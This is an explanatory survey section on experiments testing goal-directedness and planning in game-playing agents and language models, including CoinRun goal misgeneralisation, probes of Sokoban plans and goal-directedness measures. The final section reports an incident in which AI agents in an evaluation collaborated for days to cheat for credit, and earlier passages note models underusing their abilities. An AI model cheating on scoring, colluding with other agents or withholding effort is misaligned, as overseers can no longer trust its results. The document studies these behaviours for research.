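When the model writes the skills itself, one generalist can in effect produce a specialist for each game. *AutoPILOT* (2026) uses this approach to work around the model's slow responses. GPT-6.1 Sol writes small programs that read the screen and play between the model's decisions, so the game doesn't have to wait. But it is easier to write a program that can interpret the screen for flat browser games than for cluttered 3D scenes. In fast games with enemies, most wins came after a failed first attempt and a restart.

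## Experiments on goals and planning

Suppose a video game always puts a coin at the right-hand end of the level. A player looking for the coin and a player that just runs right will both collect it every time, so testing them on more levels like this can't tell them apart. Researchers need an experiment in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. They can change the environment, change the goal, or look inside the network for a plan and alter it to see whether the behaviour changes too.

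### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The researchers used RL to train specialists on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The specialists still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

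This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. The reward was specified correctly, since the policy received it only for reaching the coin. But in the training levels, heading for the right-hand end led to the same reward as heading for the coin.

The players' behavior also fits descriptions other than "run to the end", because they might have been heading for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the player went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Their training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates the return to guide the policy's learning. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So although the two networks had trained together on one reward,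 they had learned different substitutes for it, moving right for the policy and being near the wall for the critic.

More varied training helped. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the players much more likely to go for it. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), describes a replication in which a player trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

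Other habits were more persistent. In one maze game, a mouse trained with cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide even when the cheese's position around it varied, until the variation became quite large. In another game, players needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The players trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally a player spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

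To test whether these policies pursue the wrong goal or just fail, Langosco and colleagues took Orseau and colleagues' method for calculating the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, and applied it to paths through a small grid. A policy that always went to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. For a policy that had memorised a single route, and moved randomly when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is impractical for a game as large as CoinRun, so there the claim that players pursue the wrong goal depends on how they behaved in the altered levels. They kept heading right around all sorts of obstacles, which supports the claim. But "right" isn't an outcome that a player can finish bringing about, and one could reasonably call running right a skilful habit.

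### Training a second goal

A specialist like this takes no instructions, so changing its goal requires retraining it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) did this with agents in simple mazes. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which produced another 96 agents. They put every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The tests covered 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair.

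Nothing in the training taught the agents how to choose between these pairs, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If a red cross scores 2, a black cross 1 and a blue ring 0, the formula predicts that the agent will pick the red cross over the black cross 73% of the time, the black cross over the ring 73%, and the red cross over the ring 88%. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred the red cross to the black cross, the black cross to the ring, and the ring to the red cross. When the scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the formula correctly predicted which object the agent picked more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

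A system with goals should have consistent preferences, but a network that just drifts towards whatever looks most like a cross would have them too. The second round of training was more revealing. Agents still favoured features of their first object, even when those features were irrelevant to the second goal. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new shape much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could significantly change an agent's final preferences. The latest reward therefore doesn't reliably predict what a policy will pursue, even if the policy does well on it.

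It is generally hard to predict which feature a network will learn to pursue. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young had some success predicting preferences from an agent's training history, using a simple model of how the value of each feature should rise and fall. They point out that the leading AI systems also go through several stages of training. Experiments on small networks in mazes can't show whether early goals persist in the same way in a chat model.

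### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Testing a policy on altered levels can reveal what it heads for, but not whether it plans a route in advance. Gato's scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle it learned by imitation, don't show whether it does this either. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of a specialist that learned Sokoban by RL. Its network, called DRC, has no explicit world model and no built-in search like AlphaGo's, but it has time to compute because it processes the board three times before each move.

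Bush and colleagues count a system as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board in each of its three layers. To look for plans first, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another probe did the same for the player's own steps. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself, and both did far better than probes that were given the board directly.

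When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. If a shorter route was blocked, the arrows shifted to a longer one. When the player had to wait five steps before its first move, it had more time to compute, and the arrows better predicted what it then did. During training, the player started solving extra levels after such a wait at the same time as the readable plans appeared.

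A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the decisive test was to change the plan. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The player normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with patterns from random probes.

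| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' averages are imprecise because each test used only five, and their results varied enormously. But the trained probes' results were consistent and much higher. Changing the plan inside the network changed what the player did over a whole level, and the player still solved the puzzle. This is good evidence that the player chose moves partly because of where they would lead.

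*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network of this general type. The network stores future moves in particular channels, and the weights connecting these channels extend a route one square at a time. The weights encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned world model. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The network uses its knowledge of how actions change positions to plan, whereas the world-model theorem implies only that such knowledge must be recoverable from a competent system's choices.

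Plans may be unusually easy to find in Sokoban, because the network's layout matches the board square by square. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their networks also learned by trial and error. Researchers could use the same probes on a network trained only to imitate a Sokoban player, to test whether it learns to plan or only copies the player's moves.

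### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

To compare systems, it would help to have a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed one called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In words, it is how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision with k possible actions, the formula is

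MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ]

Here p_β is the prediction of a model that favours actions with better expected results for the goal, and a larger β makes it favour them more strongly.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference is a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that chooses at random has 0. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so raw scores from a short game and a long one aren't comparable.

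MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG, a measure of goal-directedness, on policies for crossing a small windy grid beside a cliff. MEG fell as they made the policies more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, even though the policies were still optimal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

Since MEG compares a goal with chance, a high value means the behaviour is unlikely to be luck, but it could still be a reflex. MEG also can't separate goals that predict the same actions. On the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" would score about equally. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that separating true goals from spurious ones might require changing the environment, as in the causal test. They also see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, because every policy that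 never acts randomly is perfectly directed towards its own actions. For a language agent, it would make more sense to measure an effect of that text, such as whether a program now works.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each of these is a slightly different goal. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

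That conclusion seems right, but experimenters can often distinguish between the two descriptions of a goal that matter to them, even though they can't test every possible one. In the CoinRun experiments, the player might have been running to the wall or just running right, and making the wall permeable was enough to tell which.

### Lack of ability and lack of effort

A weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one. Measures based on performance tend to miss this, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

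GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its abilities − random return)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model should reach 18 cm given its skill at measuring, and it builds a tower of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A second model that measures badly and is expected to reach only 16 cm scores 1 if it builds a tower of that height.

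The difficulty is in estimating what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues used a text-based world with three to five blocks, where each measurement of a block has a random error of around 10% and repeating it helps. They tested the necessary abilities one at a time, such as estimating a height or building a given tower. They then simulated how well the model would do on a larger task if it performed each part equally well. There were four larger tasks:

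- **Information gathering.** The model measures the blocks and builds the tallest two-block tower.
- **Cognitive effort.** It knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute.** It also has to build the two towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
- **Combined.** It does all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

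Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were tested in March and April 2025. Most failed to use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the text the models had to keep track of didn't explain the drop in measurements.

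Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

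All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues couldn't systematically test reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. The distinction between ability and effort is likely to stay useful after the rankings are out of date. But a low score doesn't mean that a model has no goals, because the score concerns only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, for example, in which case it could be giving up some accuracy for brevity.

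### A language agent in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, by changing its environment and looking inside the model. They gave it a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Mirroring the maze, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to how well the agent did, whereas the CoinRun players would have failed a test like that.

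The agent was less reliable when a maze contained something that looked useful but wasn't. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Collecting keys usually brings progress in games, so the agent may have learned to associate the two in training and failed to suppress that association. This failure was much milder than that of Langosco's key collectors, because the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

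Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The agent and the goal on this map were on average less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. Some errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map of the maze rather than a weak commitment to the goal. However, an imprecise map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the agent's moves overall fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map.

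The evidence that this agent plans is also weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban player. A probe predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but still low. Arghal and colleagues also replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a different maze, which changed the agent's choices only when they replaced it in every layer at once. Replacing all the activity for the maze description is close to showing the model another maze, so the result is weak evidence that the agent follows a stored plan.

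Two models can also produce similar results when only one of them plans ahead. A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet might prepare the rhyme before it starts the line, or look back at the end of the first line when it needs the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered models' activity to favour a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, altering the activity at the line break changed the rhyme, so the model had already carried information about it forward. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the intervention worked at the last word of the first line but not at the line break.

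### A common test

No published experiment seems to have applied the same measure of goal-directedness to a specialist, a generalist policy such as Gato, and a language agent. MacDermott and colleagues tested small policies in a grid, Everitt and colleagues tested only language models, and Arghal and colleagues tested a single language agent. Anyone claiming that one kind of system is more goal-directed than another therefore has to compare results from different tests.

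Researchers could in principle test all three systems on the same Sokoban boards. They could then move the targets, add a useless key and swap the controls, and calculate how well the intended goal predicts each system's moves before and after these changes. They would have to allow for differences in ability, since a language agent that misreads the board might otherwise look aimless, and report what the agent's harness lets it remember.

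### Incidents outside planned experiments

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation worked together for several days to get credit by cheating, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Effort that lasts for days and continues after setbacks is hard to explain as a series of unrelated responses. Few laboratory tests run long enough to reveal it.

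An incident still can't replace an experiment, because nobody planned a comparison. Investigators can't tell from the records what the agents would have done with another goal, a different scoring system or no contact with one another. Agents pursuing a high score, agents trying to understand the scoring and agents copying one another might leave similar records. People also investigate incidents because they are striking, so incidents give little idea of how often agents behave this way. The investigators also had only six days in total at OpenAI, according to their opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted under the same title. A controlled version would give similar agents the same task in a sealed environment and tell some of them that no one will score the result. If their goal was a high score, those agents should stop trying to cheat.
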